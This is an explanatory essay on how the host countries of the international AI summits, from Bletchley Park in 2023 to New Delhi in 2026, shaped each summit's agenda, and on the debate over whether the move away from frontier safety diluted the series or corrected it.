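# How Host Countries Changed the Agenda of the AI Summits

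## How the AI summits are run and what a host decides

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, technology companies and researchers discuss artificial intelligence (AI) and how to govern it. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since, and Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. At each summit, governments endorse a declaration, a statement of shared principles and intentions that is not legally binding.

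Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called the first summit to discuss a narrow subject: frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The British organisers worried most about catastrophic risk, the risk of very large-scale harm from AI, for example through biological or cyber attacks or through people losing control of an AI system. Later hosts changed the stated theme, first to investment and public-interest AI and then to development and access.

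| Date | Host | Official title | Approximate attendance | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | 28 invited participants (27 countries and the European Union), plus Britain | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | About 28 governments at ministerial level, with a smaller group of leaders | Seoul Declaration |
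| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit | More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| 16–20 February 2026 (extended to 21 February) | India | AI Impact Summit | Delegations from over 100 countries, with more than 20 heads of state | New Delhi declaration |

The attendance figures are only roughly comparable, because the early ones count participating governments and the later ones count everyone who attended. Even so, the New Delhi meeting was clearly a different kind of event from the one at Bletchley Park.

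### A series without a charter

No treaty or charter founded the series, and it has no fixed membership or permanent secretariat. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes how it has worked in practice. Thirty people wrote the paper, most of them at universities and policy institutes and a few at Google DeepMind, and they drew on a workshop that organisers of the earlier summits attended. They finished it shortly before the Paris summit, so it covers how the first two summits were run and the plans for the third. It uses "advanced AI" where the British government used "frontier AI", and the term includes specialised systems as well as general-purpose ones.

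International summits usually have an organisation to run them. The United Nations climate convention, for example, is a treaty that set up a secretariat, which now organises the yearly climate conferences. The AI summits started without such an organisation and still don't have one.

No group of members has the authority to say what the AI summit series is for. The series has no written mandate, so a host can introduce a new subject without asking for a change to one. This leaves the series open to agenda drift, in which its subject changes from one summit to the next without a joint decision to change its purpose.

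Velasco and colleagues argue that the summits' loose format encouraged governments to join at the start, and that leaders put more of their own prestige into an event they can shape. That prestige helps the host's negotiators get promises from other governments and companies. They also see drawbacks, including uneven record-keeping and knowledge that is lost when one host's team hands over to the next. They are unsure how much credit the loose format deserves, because the personal efforts of the British and French leaders could explain the strong turnout just as well.

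### What falls to the host

A host's most visible choice is the summit's title. Hosts changed it from "Safety" to "Action" and then to "Impact", and did not need any other government's approval. The Swiss government has already set the date, theme and two strategic priorities for the Geneva summit and appointed a delegate to help shape the programme, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

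The host also decides whom to invite. Britain chose the 28 participants for the first day at Bletchley Park, including China, and then held a smaller leaders' session on the second day, which produced a separate statement on safety testing. Velasco and colleagues report that the same 28 took part in Seoul, but the governments that endorsed the Seoul ministerial statement included Mexico and New Zealand, which were new, and not Brazil, China or Ireland. France then invited a much larger group. A larger group has more legitimacy and looks less like a club of rich countries, but it finds it harder to agree on anything specific or demanding. The host settles much of this trade-off by choosing the guests, before anyone discusses the declaration.

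The host also decides how to divide the preparatory work. France set up open working groups in the months before its summit. India had seven working groups under three headings (People, Planet and Progress), covering subjects that included economic growth, access to computing resources, science, and "safe and trusted AI". By the time of the summit, a subject with its own working group has officials who know it and proposals for leaders to announce, while any other subject depends on somebody raising it late.

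How the declarations are written is less well documented. The summits have no secretariat, so the host's officials presumably write the first draft and then negotiate it with the other delegations. Whoever writes the first draft has an advantage, because the others must use time and goodwill to get each change they want. But a government that dislikes the result can refuse to endorse it, as the United States and Britain did in Paris. The British government complained that the text did not go far enough on global governance or national security.

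The host can add almost any events it likes around the formal meeting. The exhibition in New Delhi had more than 300 exhibitors from 30 countries, and company executives met government leaders at a roundtable on the evening of the leaders' plenary. The host has to find the money for such events. When the Swiss government first offered to hold a summit, it expected to pay for it from existing budgets, outside contributions and sponsorship. Having to find this money gives a government good reason to want a programme that pleases its own voters and businesses, and sponsors may have their own preferences.

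Last, the host decides whether to review promises made at earlier summits. In Seoul, AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises on managing severe risks, and agreed to present their risk-management frameworks in Paris. No standing body could require the French organisers to review what the companies had promised, or India to return to it a year later. Velasco and colleagues list tracking commitments among the jobs a secretariat could do.

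### How a country becomes host

In practice, a government that wants to host an AI summit volunteers, talks to the current host and waits for a suitable moment to announce the result. Velasco and colleagues call this process ad hoc. There is no election or rota. The G7 group of rich democracies, by contrast, rotates its presidency in a fixed order, and countries bid to host the UN climate conferences.

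Britain co-organised the Seoul summit six months after hosting its own. Before India hosted a summit, its prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the one in Paris with the French president, Emmanuel Macron. As that meeting ended, the French presidency announced that India would hold the next one.

The Swiss bid is the best documented. Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government who had been at Bletchley Park, told the Paris summit that his country was interested in hosting. The government made the offer public on 25 June 2025. The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) proposed Geneva as the venue and assigned two ministries to prepare the summit with India. The benefits it listed included a part in shaping the debate on AI governance and a stronger reputation for Switzerland as a centre of research. The government had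 secured the financing by January 2026. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reported that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, confirmed the plan in New Delhi in February 2026 and said that Switzerland would work with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028.

Accounts of the Emirati role in Geneva differ. Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026), which carried a report from the Emirati state news agency, described the Emirates as co-chair of the 2027 summit with Switzerland. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*, an Indian report of Parmelin's announcement, uses the word "partner". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications mentions no co-chair in its August 2026 outline of the summit. No charter defines a co-chair's rights, so it is hard to know how much the title matters.

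Hosts seem to be forming a habit of helping with the summit before their own, as India did in Paris and the Emirates expect to do in Geneva. This is not a rule, since Switzerland did not co-chair New Delhi. In a fuller version of this arrangement, which diplomats call a troika, the previous, current and next hosts plan together. Velasco and colleagues want the series to adopt it formally. They also complained that governments could not plan across several summits without knowing who would host them. The announcements in New Delhi eased that problem by making the next two hosts public, but did not settle what either summit would be about.

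### Three kinds of power over an agenda

Political scientists have studied a similar position in the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate EU laws. A different member state holds the Council's presidency every six months and chairs most of its meetings. In *The Agenda-Shaping Powers of the EU Council Presidency*, Jonas Tallberg (2003) argues that a chair can shape an agenda in three ways, and that scholars, who had long regarded the job as responsibility without power, had looked for influence too narrowly. His cases come mainly from the six presidencies between 1999 and 2001.

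Tallberg uses "agenda-setting" in a special sense, to mean adding a new item to the agenda. *Many Policies, Little Time* (Vaznonytė 2018) likens it to policy entrepreneurship. France set the agenda in this sense at the Paris summit by adding tracks on the future of work and on innovation and culture, subjects well outside the safety of frontier systems.

Agenda-structuring means deciding how much prominence and time each item gets once it is on the agenda. India kept safety on its programme but assigned it to one of seven working groups, so safety had a far smaller share of the programme than at Bletchley Park.

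Agenda exclusion means keeping an item off the agenda. Britain confined the first summit to frontier AI, which largely excluded questions such as AI's environmental impact. France added that topic fifteen months later. Exclusion is the hardest of these powers to prove. Vaznonytė calls it a neglected, "negative face of power" and looked for it by following EU laws through each stage of the process and checking for deliberate delays. AI summits leave no comparable record, so it is hard to tell whether the host refused a missing topic or nobody proposed it.

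There is some statistical evidence that a change of chair shifts attention between subjects. *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency* (Häge 2017) measured how long the Council's working parties met each month from 1995 to 2014 and what share of that time went to each policy area. In almost every area, a considerable part of the variation over time coincided with changes of presidency. The study did not measure what each presidency wanted, so it could not show that attention shifted towards the subjects the new chair preferred. Häge also cites a 2013 study by Alexandrova and Timmermans that found no overall effect of the presidency on the agenda of the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet. The European Council resembles an AI summit more closely than a working party does, so the working-party finding may not apply to AI summits.

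The case for applying this account of EU presidencies to AI summit hosts rests partly on an earlier paper. *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining* (Tallberg, 2002) treats the chair as a general feature of multilateral conferences, with the job of managing the agenda, structuring the talks and brokering agreement. The case also rests on the fact that a summit host faces far fewer constraints. An EU presidency inherits unfinished business from its predecessor and depends on the European Commission to propose laws. Other member states expect it to chair neutrally, and any of them can demand that an item go on the agenda. Since the EU introduced joint programmes, each presidency also works within an 18-month plan that it agrees with two others. An AI summit host faces none of these rules. However, an EU presidency presides over the making of binding law, while a summit host can offer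 other governments only a voluntary text, which they can decline to sign.

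## What each host put on the agenda, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

All four hosts used their summits to advance plans for their own AI industries. Britain did so even though its summit dealt mainly with the dangers of AI, while the leaders of France and India talked openly about investment. Differences between the hosts' plans help to explain why their programmes differed.

### Britain: misuse and loss of control

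*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the idea of a British-led AI summit to a House of Lords committee, which in 2018 proposed a global summit in London by the end of 2019. The committee had heard how far Britain lagged behind the United States and China in AI investment, and it wanted the country to find a "realistic role", such as bringing other countries together. Its focus was the ethical use of AI. It thought the real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines, and it worried about bias, privacy and the market power of a few large companies.

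By the time the UK government announced a summit, on 7 June 2023, the subject had changed. A week earlier, dozens of prominent experts had compared the danger from AI to pandemics and nuclear weapons. *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cited their warning, then gave national reasons for hosting: Britain's AI sector employed 50,000 people and contributed £3.7 billion to the economy, and leaving the European Union (EU) allowed the country to act faster. It also announced that Palantir, an American data company, would put its European headquarters for AI development in Britain.

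Five days later, Sunak made the link between safety and national advantage more explicit. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), he told technology companies that he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. He had already set up an expert taskforce with £100 million, and he announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give it early or priority access to their models for safety research. Few other governments could match that, which gave Britain a reason to choose safety, a subject its officials would know better than most of their guests.

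The UK government published five objectives for the summit in September. Four concerned the safety of frontier AI, and the fifth was to show how safe development would let people use AI for good. The government's introduction to the summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), narrowed the subject to two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control. It linked loss of control to advanced systems that do not follow the values and intentions people want them to. The scope also included a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities, because nobody could be sure how general the riskiest future systems would be.

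Misinformation, bias and mass automation fell largely outside this scope. The government said that national governments and existing international processes could deal with them better, and it pointed to work at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe and the G7. This argument does not depend on those harms being minor, and the government denied thinking they were.

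The programme followed the same priorities without keeping to them strictly. According to the UK government's programme for the *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the first day had eight roundtables. Four dealt with risks:

- misuse of frontier AI, including risks to biosecurity and cybersecurity;
- unpredictable leaps in what the systems can do;
- loss of human control and oversight;
- the integration of frontier AI into society, which covered elections, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality.

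Participants in the other four roundtables discussed what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. The session on developers included risk thresholds, meaning levels of danger or capability beyond which a system should not be built or released without further safeguards. The day ended with a panel on AI in education. So one of the eight roundtables dealt with the wider social harms, and it had a lot to cover.

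Not all delegates accepted this balance. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a range of views on which risks should come first. Many participants wanted governments to address current harms alongside frontier risks, and some raised developing countries' limited access to the technology. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa. The subjects that France and India later put first were therefore minor topics at Bletchley Park.

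The summary also listed more ambitious ideas for later meetings. Some participants wanted to turn voluntary commitments into law. Others suggested requiring developers to prove a model safe before releasing it, or having governments begin testing models during training. Participants agreed to return to these ideas at the next "AI Safety Summits", in South Korea and France. The British organisers evidently expected safety to remain the subject of later summits, but neither South Korea nor France kept the title.

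Britain announced its own state-backed AI safety institute, the first in the world, to test advanced AI systems and study their risks. The existing taskforce became the institute, with priority access to a new supercomputer in Bristol and partnerships with the United States and Singapore. The UK government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, described the institute as a "global hub" and Britain as well placed to become "the home of AI safety". Two other results of the summit gave British officials a continuing role. Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, which became the International AI Safety Report, and a group of governments and companies agreed that states should test new models before release.

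By then, Britain had replaced regulation with testing in its offer. A week before the summit, in his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He also argued that leading in safe AI would bring jobs and investment. His government therefore had an economic motive for putting safety first, as later hosts did for their own priorities. The concern about safety could still have been sincere. His government published three papers on the risks, one of which drew on intelligence assessments, and he invited China although he expected criticism for it.

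### South Korea: innovation and inclusivity beside safety

South Korea co-hosted the next summit with Britain, which is probably one reason so much of the Bletchley Park agenda survived. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists the three priorities the two governments agreed on: safety, innovation and inclusivity. Inclusivity meant sharing the opportunities and benefits of AI fairly. Yoon Suk Yeol, then the South Korean president, presented the addition of innovation and inclusivity as his country's contribution. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), he recalled that governments had discussed safety at Bletchley Park and said that Seoul would "expand the scope".

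Yoon already had a framework to promote. In September 2023 his government had published a Digital Bill of Rights based on freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity, and he had called for new digital rules in speeches at the United Nations and the Sorbonne. Two of the three Seoul themes, safety and innovation, appear in that list, and the third, inclusivity, is close to solidarity. The risks he named in Seoul also came from this digital agenda. He spoke of a deepening digital divide and fake news made with deepfakes, whereas Sunak had spoken of biological weapons and loss of control.

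Yoon's government also had an industrial plan. The month before the summit, it unveiled an initiative on AI and semiconductors that it hoped would make South Korea one of the world's top three AI countries. A presidential official told Asia Economy that safety was one of its main concerns (*Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*). The president's office also said that hosting the summit reflected the country's determination to secure global leadership. In his *Opening Remarks* (2024) to a parallel forum, Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul argued that a country producing both AI software and hardware was well placed to help write the rules.

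The leaders met by video on 21 May 2024, and the organisers asked selected participants to report on how they were keeping the promises made at Bletchley Park. Ministers met in person the next day. According to the UK government's programme for the *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), their first session covered safety, including the work of the new institutes and the interim version of Bengio's report. The second, on "sustainability and resilience", covered energy and environmental threats, effects on jobs, misinformation and bias.

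Ministers at that second session in Seoul already had AI's effects on the environment and work on their programme. This complicates the usual account of the series, in which the change of subject begins nine months later at Macron's summit in Paris. Britain co-chaired the discussion with South Korea, although in 2023 it had argued that other forums were the best place to address mass automation and bias.

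South Korea's foreign ministry also ran the AI Global Forum alongside the ministers' meeting. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, noted in *The AI Seoul Summit* that the two events took place in the same location with mostly the same participants. At the forum, 14 companies announced a Seoul AI Business Pledge. Six of the companies listed in the Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024) were South Korean: Samsung Electronics, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT, Naver and Kakao. The signatories promised to develop AI responsibly and share its benefits more widely, and the science minister said they had agreed to use watermarks to identify AI-generated content.

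The day before, 16 organisations had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they promised not to develop highly advanced systems if they could not reduce the risks enough. The Seoul summit produced two sets of company promises in two days, one continuing the British agenda and one covering the subjects South Korea had added. South Korea mostly added subjects without removing safety, which had its own ministerial session. Ten countries and the EU also signed a statement of intent to link their safety institutes in a network.

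South Korea's own announcement also stayed close to the British model. Yoon said publicly for the first time that the country would set up an AI safety institute, and officials planned to open it within the year. It would be a national research body, working with university institutes and with safety centres at companies such as SK, Samsung and Naver. The government regarded safety research partly as an industrial technology, so it had a commercial reason to keep safety on the agenda.

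### France: five tracks and an investment drive

The French government decided early to give safety a smaller place. Around the time of the Seoul summit, its officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris. Macron had recently described an AI "battle" in five areas (talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance), and CSIS expected safety to fall under governance.

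The five tracks that France finally chose had different names:

- **Public-interest AI** was about building data, tools and infrastructure that anyone can use, so that useful AI does not depend on a few companies.
- **The future of work** dealt with the effects of AI on jobs and working conditions.
- **Innovation and culture** covered the growth of AI industries and their effects on creative work.
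- **Trust in AI** was the track for safety and security, and the place where the organisers planned to discuss Bengio's report.
- **Global governance** concerned cooperation between governments and the many international bodies already working on AI.

Sustainability and access for developing countries were also themes throughout the programme. The French organisers had a much longer list of problems than Britain's and included a wider range of harms, but they gave less room to catastrophic ones. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, warned in her opening address that the environmental course of AI was "unsustainable". Christy Hoffman, the head of the international union federation UNI Global Union, warned that productivity gains from AI could increase inequality.

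Macron himself, however, emphasized opportunity. Laura Caroli, writing for CSIS in *France's AI Action Summit*, read the change of name from "safety" to "action" as a move towards AI adoption. She also noted that when Macron described a European model, he spoke of protecting intellectual property, creativity, and children and teenagers, but did not mention fundamental rights, safety or trustworthiness, which had been central to the EU's approach since 2020.

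The headlines matched the five areas of Macron's "battle" more closely than the five official tracks. Macron announced more than €109 billion of investment in AI in France over the next few years, most of which was to come from private and foreign investors. The largest part, between €30 billion and €50 billion, was for a data centre campus that the United Arab Emirates would finance. The Canadian investment firm Brookfield accounted for another €20 billion. The total counts investors' commitments rather than money they had already spent.

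Data centres need large, steady supplies of electricity, and French nuclear power stations can provide it with low carbon emissions. Macron promoted this advantage by telling his audience that in France they could "plug, baby, plug", a contrast with Donald Trump's slogan about drilling for oil. Putting sustainability on the summit's agenda also helped France attract data centres, because countries with plenty of low-carbon power become more appealing when others care about emissions. France probably believed in the environmental cause as well.

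Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also announced InvestAI, a plan to add €50 billion to the €150 billion that a group of companies and investors had already pledged. Macron called on the EU to simplify its rules, complaining that Europe was too slow for investors. None of these announcements required the agreement of the other governments at the summit. CSIS judged that the summit's size helped France attract interest in its AI sector.

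The public-interest track produced a foundation called Current AI, which the French government announced on the second day. It had a $400 million endowment to pay for high-quality datasets and for open-source tools and infrastructure. Its backers included Germany, Finland, Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Switzerland, along with charitable foundations and companies such as Salesforce. The endowment was worth less than half of one per cent of the investment that Macron announced for France. The comparison is rough, because a grant-making foundation does not need to buy data centres, but it gives some idea of how much larger the commercial announcements were than the public-interest ones.

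Other results also matched the new tracks. France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union (the UN's agency for digital technology) launched a Coalition for Sustainable AI, whose supporters included 11 countries and 37 technology companies. Governments agreed to set up a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and a platform and incubator for public-interest AI. CSIS thought there were few concrete actions for such broad aims, and that the environmental promises in particular lacked substance.

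The organisers formally included safety in the trust track, and Bengio's group published its first full report less than two weeks before the summit. But Caroli found that safety had almost disappeared from the official texts and that leaders played it down in their speeches. It was discussed instead at some of the roughly 100 side events, held over about ten days, where Bengio spoke often and researchers debated loss of human control. Many of the companies that had promised safety frameworks in Seoul had written them by then. According to CSIS, none presented its framework at the summit, and company representatives talked about innovation and showed new products. That was the companies' choice, though the French programme gave them little reason to present their frameworks.

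Safety therefore lost more prominence in Paris than it lost space on the official agenda. Delegates could discuss catastrophic risk for days, but the heads of government were mostly elsewhere. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

India's influence was already visible in Paris, where Modi, as co-chair, urged governments to "democratise technology" and ensure access for everyone, particularly in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). He made that the central theme of the New Delhi summit a year later.

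### India: access, development and seven working groups

India was the first host from the Global South. Its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology organised the summit through the IndiaAI Mission, the national programme for developing AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, described New Delhi as "something quite different" from Bletchley Park because it centred the discussion on AI's real-world effects.

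A week before the summit, Abhishek Singh, the head of the mission and one of the lead organisers, explained the agenda to the AI news site Transformer. Its article *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* reported three main goals. Countries would discuss how to use AI to empower people and promote innovation. India would present itself as "the service provider for AI for the whole world". The summit would also work on "democratizing access to compute, datasets, and algorithms" (compute is the computing power that AI systems need). Many governments could share the first and third goals, but the second is openly a sales pitch for India.

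The organisers used Sanskrit names for the programme's three guiding principles, or "sutras" (People, Planet and Progress), and for the seven working groups under them, called "chakras" after the centres of energy in the body. Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a detailed reference page, lists the groups' leaders and results. The groups worked between October 2025 and January 2026, holding meetings in cities across India that delegates could also join online. An Indian official or academic led each group, usually with one or two foreign governments as co-chairs. The summit's final package included seven voluntary initiatives, one for each group.

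| Working group | Foreign co-chairs | Corresponding initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Human capital | Philippines, Rwanda | Principles and a playbook on training workers for AI |
| Inclusion for social empowerment | Switzerland, Nigeria | Voluntary platform on the use of AI for social empowerment |
| Safe and trusted AI | Brazil, Japan | Trusted AI Commons |
| Science | None listed | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
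| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | France | Principles on resilient and efficient AI, with an infrastructure playbook |
| Democratising AI resources | Egypt, Kenya | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic development and social good | Netherlands, Indonesia | Global AI Impact Commons |

The choice of co-chairs shows India's priorities more clearly than the names of the groups do. Seven of the eleven foreign co-chairs were developing countries. The list does not include the United States or China, where companies build the most capable systems, or Britain, which had started the series. France led the group on energy and efficiency, continuing a theme from its own summit, and Switzerland, the next host, helped lead the one on inclusion.

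Transformer thought it telling that Singh mentioned access to resources last. But it also concluded that if the summit had any single priority, it was bringing the Global South into the conversation, and the working groups support that conclusion. Developing countries' access to AI had come up in discussion at Bletchley Park, but in New Delhi it had a working group, co-chaired by Egypt and Kenya, and a charter at the end of the summit.

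#### Computing power for India and for others

Access to computing power matters to developing countries because training a large AI system takes thousands of specialised chips, and running one for millions of users takes many more. Most of these chips are in a few rich countries and China. A government without them has to rent computing power from foreign companies or do without its own systems.

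India's most concrete promise on this subject was a domestic one, to add more than 20,000 graphics processing units, the chips most often used for AI, to the 38,000 already available through its national computing portal. The working group produced a voluntary charter for other countries. Some companies also made promises, including Microsoft, which said it was on course to invest $50 billion by the end of the decade in bringing AI to lower-income countries. But the summit did not create an international pool of chips or a fund to buy them, so "democratising access" remained largely a principle for most of the governments attending.

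Ashwini Vaishnaw, the information technology minister, set out the national strategy in his speech at the opening ceremony. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) reported that he based it on democratisation, scale and sovereignty, and divided it into five layers: applications, models, computing power, talent and energy. At the summit, the Indian company Sarvam AI launched new language models, the larger with 105 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The government-backed BharatGen project presented a smaller model that works in 22 Indian languages.

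These launches gave some substance to Singh's second goal, since a country that wants to provide AI services to the world needs products of its own. They also show why India and other developing countries care about language. Most Indians do not speak English as their first language, so a system that works well only in English is of limited use to them.

#### The working group on safe and trusted AI

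Singh told Transformer that the safety and security of frontier models "remain on the table". Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, led the working group on safe and trusted AI with Brazil and Japan. The group met in Chennai in December 2025 and held a public conference on AI safety and governance at the same time. Transformer considered this an improvement on Paris, whose organisers, in its view, had largely ignored the risks.

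The group planned to deliver the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools for tasks such as testing AI systems and reducing bias, and a "global governance framework for AI", about which Transformer could find few details before the summit. Only the commons appears among the seven initiatives Abraham lists. Such tools can help a country with little technical expertise check a system it wants to use in its hospitals or schools. They do much less to influence what the largest developers build, which had been the purpose of the developers' roundtable at Bletchley Park.

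Singh acknowledged the change in emphasis, saying that the conversation had "moved on from Bletchley Park" and that over the previous two years "the worst has not come true". This is weak evidence about future systems, because nobody at Bletchley Park had said that the risk was real only if a catastrophe happened by 2026. But Singh's view does explain why an organiser with seven subjects to cover would not put safety first. Some researchers used the summit to change who takes part in safety work. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, and several partner organisations planned to use the summit to launch a research network on AI safety in the Global South.

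#### What the companies promised

On 19 February, Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary promises by AI companies. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy DGA Group, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian company Sarvam among the signatories. Having an Indian company sign alongside the three leading American developers served the host's purposes.

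Under the first commitment, companies agreed to analyse how people use their AI systems and publish the findings in anonymised and aggregated form (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The Indian ministry wanted evidence on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. Knowing which tasks people are handing over to AI helps a government judge which workers will need retraining.

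Singh had been asking for something close to this before the summit. He told Transformer that he wanted companies to make usage data available to "sovereign governments", and admitted that getting them to agree was a "work in progress". The companies agreed to publish general findings, which lets each one decide what to count and how much detail to give. The promise required little change from at least one signatory, Anthropic, which was already publishing data of this kind. It could still be useful if the others follow, because governments could then compare several companies.

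The second commitment is to strengthen multilingual and contextual evaluations, which test how well AI systems work in different languages and cultural settings. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the commitment the first of its kind and credits years of research and advocacy, but notes that it is not binding. Such tests serve safety as well as commercial purposes. Developers do much of their testing in English, and a safeguard that stops a harmful answer in English may fail when somebody asks the same question in another language.

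Fortune called the two promises "safety commitments", but DGA Group wrote that safety was not a core theme of the summit and saw them as a sign of a different approach, one concerned with jobs, languages and fair access. DGA Group's description fits better. Multilingual testing extends safety work to people whom developers had tended to neglect, but neither promise requires a company to hold back a system that it cannot make safe. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all promised to do that 21 months earlier in Seoul, at a summit hosted by two other countries.

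## Three readings of the change: dilution, correction and endurance

People who follow the summits mostly agree that the subject changed, but they disagree about whether that was a loss. In *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026), Nidhi Singh, a researcher at Carnegie India, asked whether the Paris summit's turn away from frontier risks had diluted the safety agenda or was a necessary correction. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment and one of the few people who attended all four summits, offered to "split the difference" and called the turn "predictable and reasonable".

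Most commentators see the change as either a dilution or a correction. Those who see dilution think the original topic lost attention, time and commitments as hosts added other topics or put them first. Those who see a correction think the original topic was too narrow and that later hosts fixed this. A smaller group cares most that the summits endure, and accepts that each host will choose the subject, because that freedom persuades leaders to host and attend.

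### Dilution

The case for dilution starts with what the early summits achieved. Britain invited 28 participants to discuss one subject. Within seven months the series had produced a declaration on frontier risks, an interim scientific report and safety promises from companies in North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. Transformer linked those results to the small number of countries involved and wrote, a week before the New Delhi summit, that nobody expected similar results there.

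Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded AI Safety Connect, a group that organises international talks on AI governance, told Transformer he was worried that the "broadening leads to a dilution of what was started at Bletchley". India's summit had seven working groups, and he said a good consultant would advise the organisers to "push one thing, maybe two". Leaders spend only a day or two at a summit and their officials have a few months to prepare, so seven subjects compete for the same ministers, negotiators and headlines. Catastrophic risk is likely to get little attention because it needs a lot of technical preparation and gives leaders little to announce.

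Velasco and colleagues cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to argue for a narrow scope. They thought its clear boundaries helped it phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They believed a summit on frontier AI could also discuss the benefits of the same systems, as Seoul did, without losing focus. They were warier of the French approach, which included problems not specific to the most capable systems. They feared it would shift attention from the few companies that build those systems to a much larger group, and draw the talks into disputes over issues such as social media regulation.

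Speaking to Transformer a year later, Lucia Velasco put more emphasis on who was invited. She asked "what would be the incentive for an AI superpower" to discuss national security with a country that has no advanced AI industry. She thought it would make no sense to include every government in the world in a discussion of a new model that had shown "signs of rogue behavior." If she is right, adding themes does harm mainly because it brings in more participants, because the United States and China have most of the information that matters and will share less of it in a larger meeting.

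The added subjects also had other forums. Transformer pointed out that the United Nations and others already worked on AI in the public interest, while Velasco and colleagues knew of no other forum dedicated to the most capable systems. When a summit spends less time on catastrophic risk, that time is therefore hard to make up elsewhere.

The angriest statements of this view followed the Paris summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, that the organisers had "excised" discussion of risk rather than just deprioritised it. Companies presented their safety frameworks off site, at sessions that participants had hastily arranged in hotels. Delegates discussed the International AI Safety Report in a back room. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, by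 Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, described banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction" and noted that the programme included no follow-up on the companies' promises from Seoul.

Yoshua Bengio wrote on X that world leaders needed to take the risks "much more seriously" and that the Paris summit had missed the opportunity to do so, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). CSIS reported "extreme disappointment" among civil society groups that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley Park. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, urged governments not to sign the Paris statement because it was so vague.

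Commentators often quote Anthropic on the same side, but it wanted more topics as well as more urgency. In a statement after the summit, the company asked for three subjects at the top of the next agenda: keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states in AI, the security risks of advanced systems, and the disruption AI could bring to the economy. Only the security risks had been central at Bletchley Park.

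Several of these witnesses had a stake in the original agenda. Bengio had chaired the report that the French organisers sidelined. He, Miailhe and Velasco also helped to write the 2025 paper on the future of the series, so their judgments are not independent of one another. Executives at OpenAI had no such grievance but gave a similar account. They told Axios that in private meetings government leaders were more interested in getting huge data centres built in their countries than in safety. OpenAI wants those data centres too, but that gave it no reason to claim falsely that leaders were neglecting safety. Sam Altman, its chief executive, noticed a "very different energy" from Bletchley Park and Seoul and seemed happy with it.

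The Seoul summit is hard to reconcile with the dilution argument. South Korea had already widened the agenda by then, although Transformer called safety the "sole focus" of the first two summits. Seoul also produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the most concrete promises companies made in the series. If every added theme made the series less focused, Seoul should have produced less than Bletchley Park did.

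One answer is that Seoul kept the conditions that mattered. Britain was still a co-host, the guest list was about the same size, and safety had its own ministerial session. This is a good answer, but it changes the claim. If it is right, the damage comes from long guest lists and hosts with other priorities, and the number of themes matters much less than Miailhe's advice suggests.

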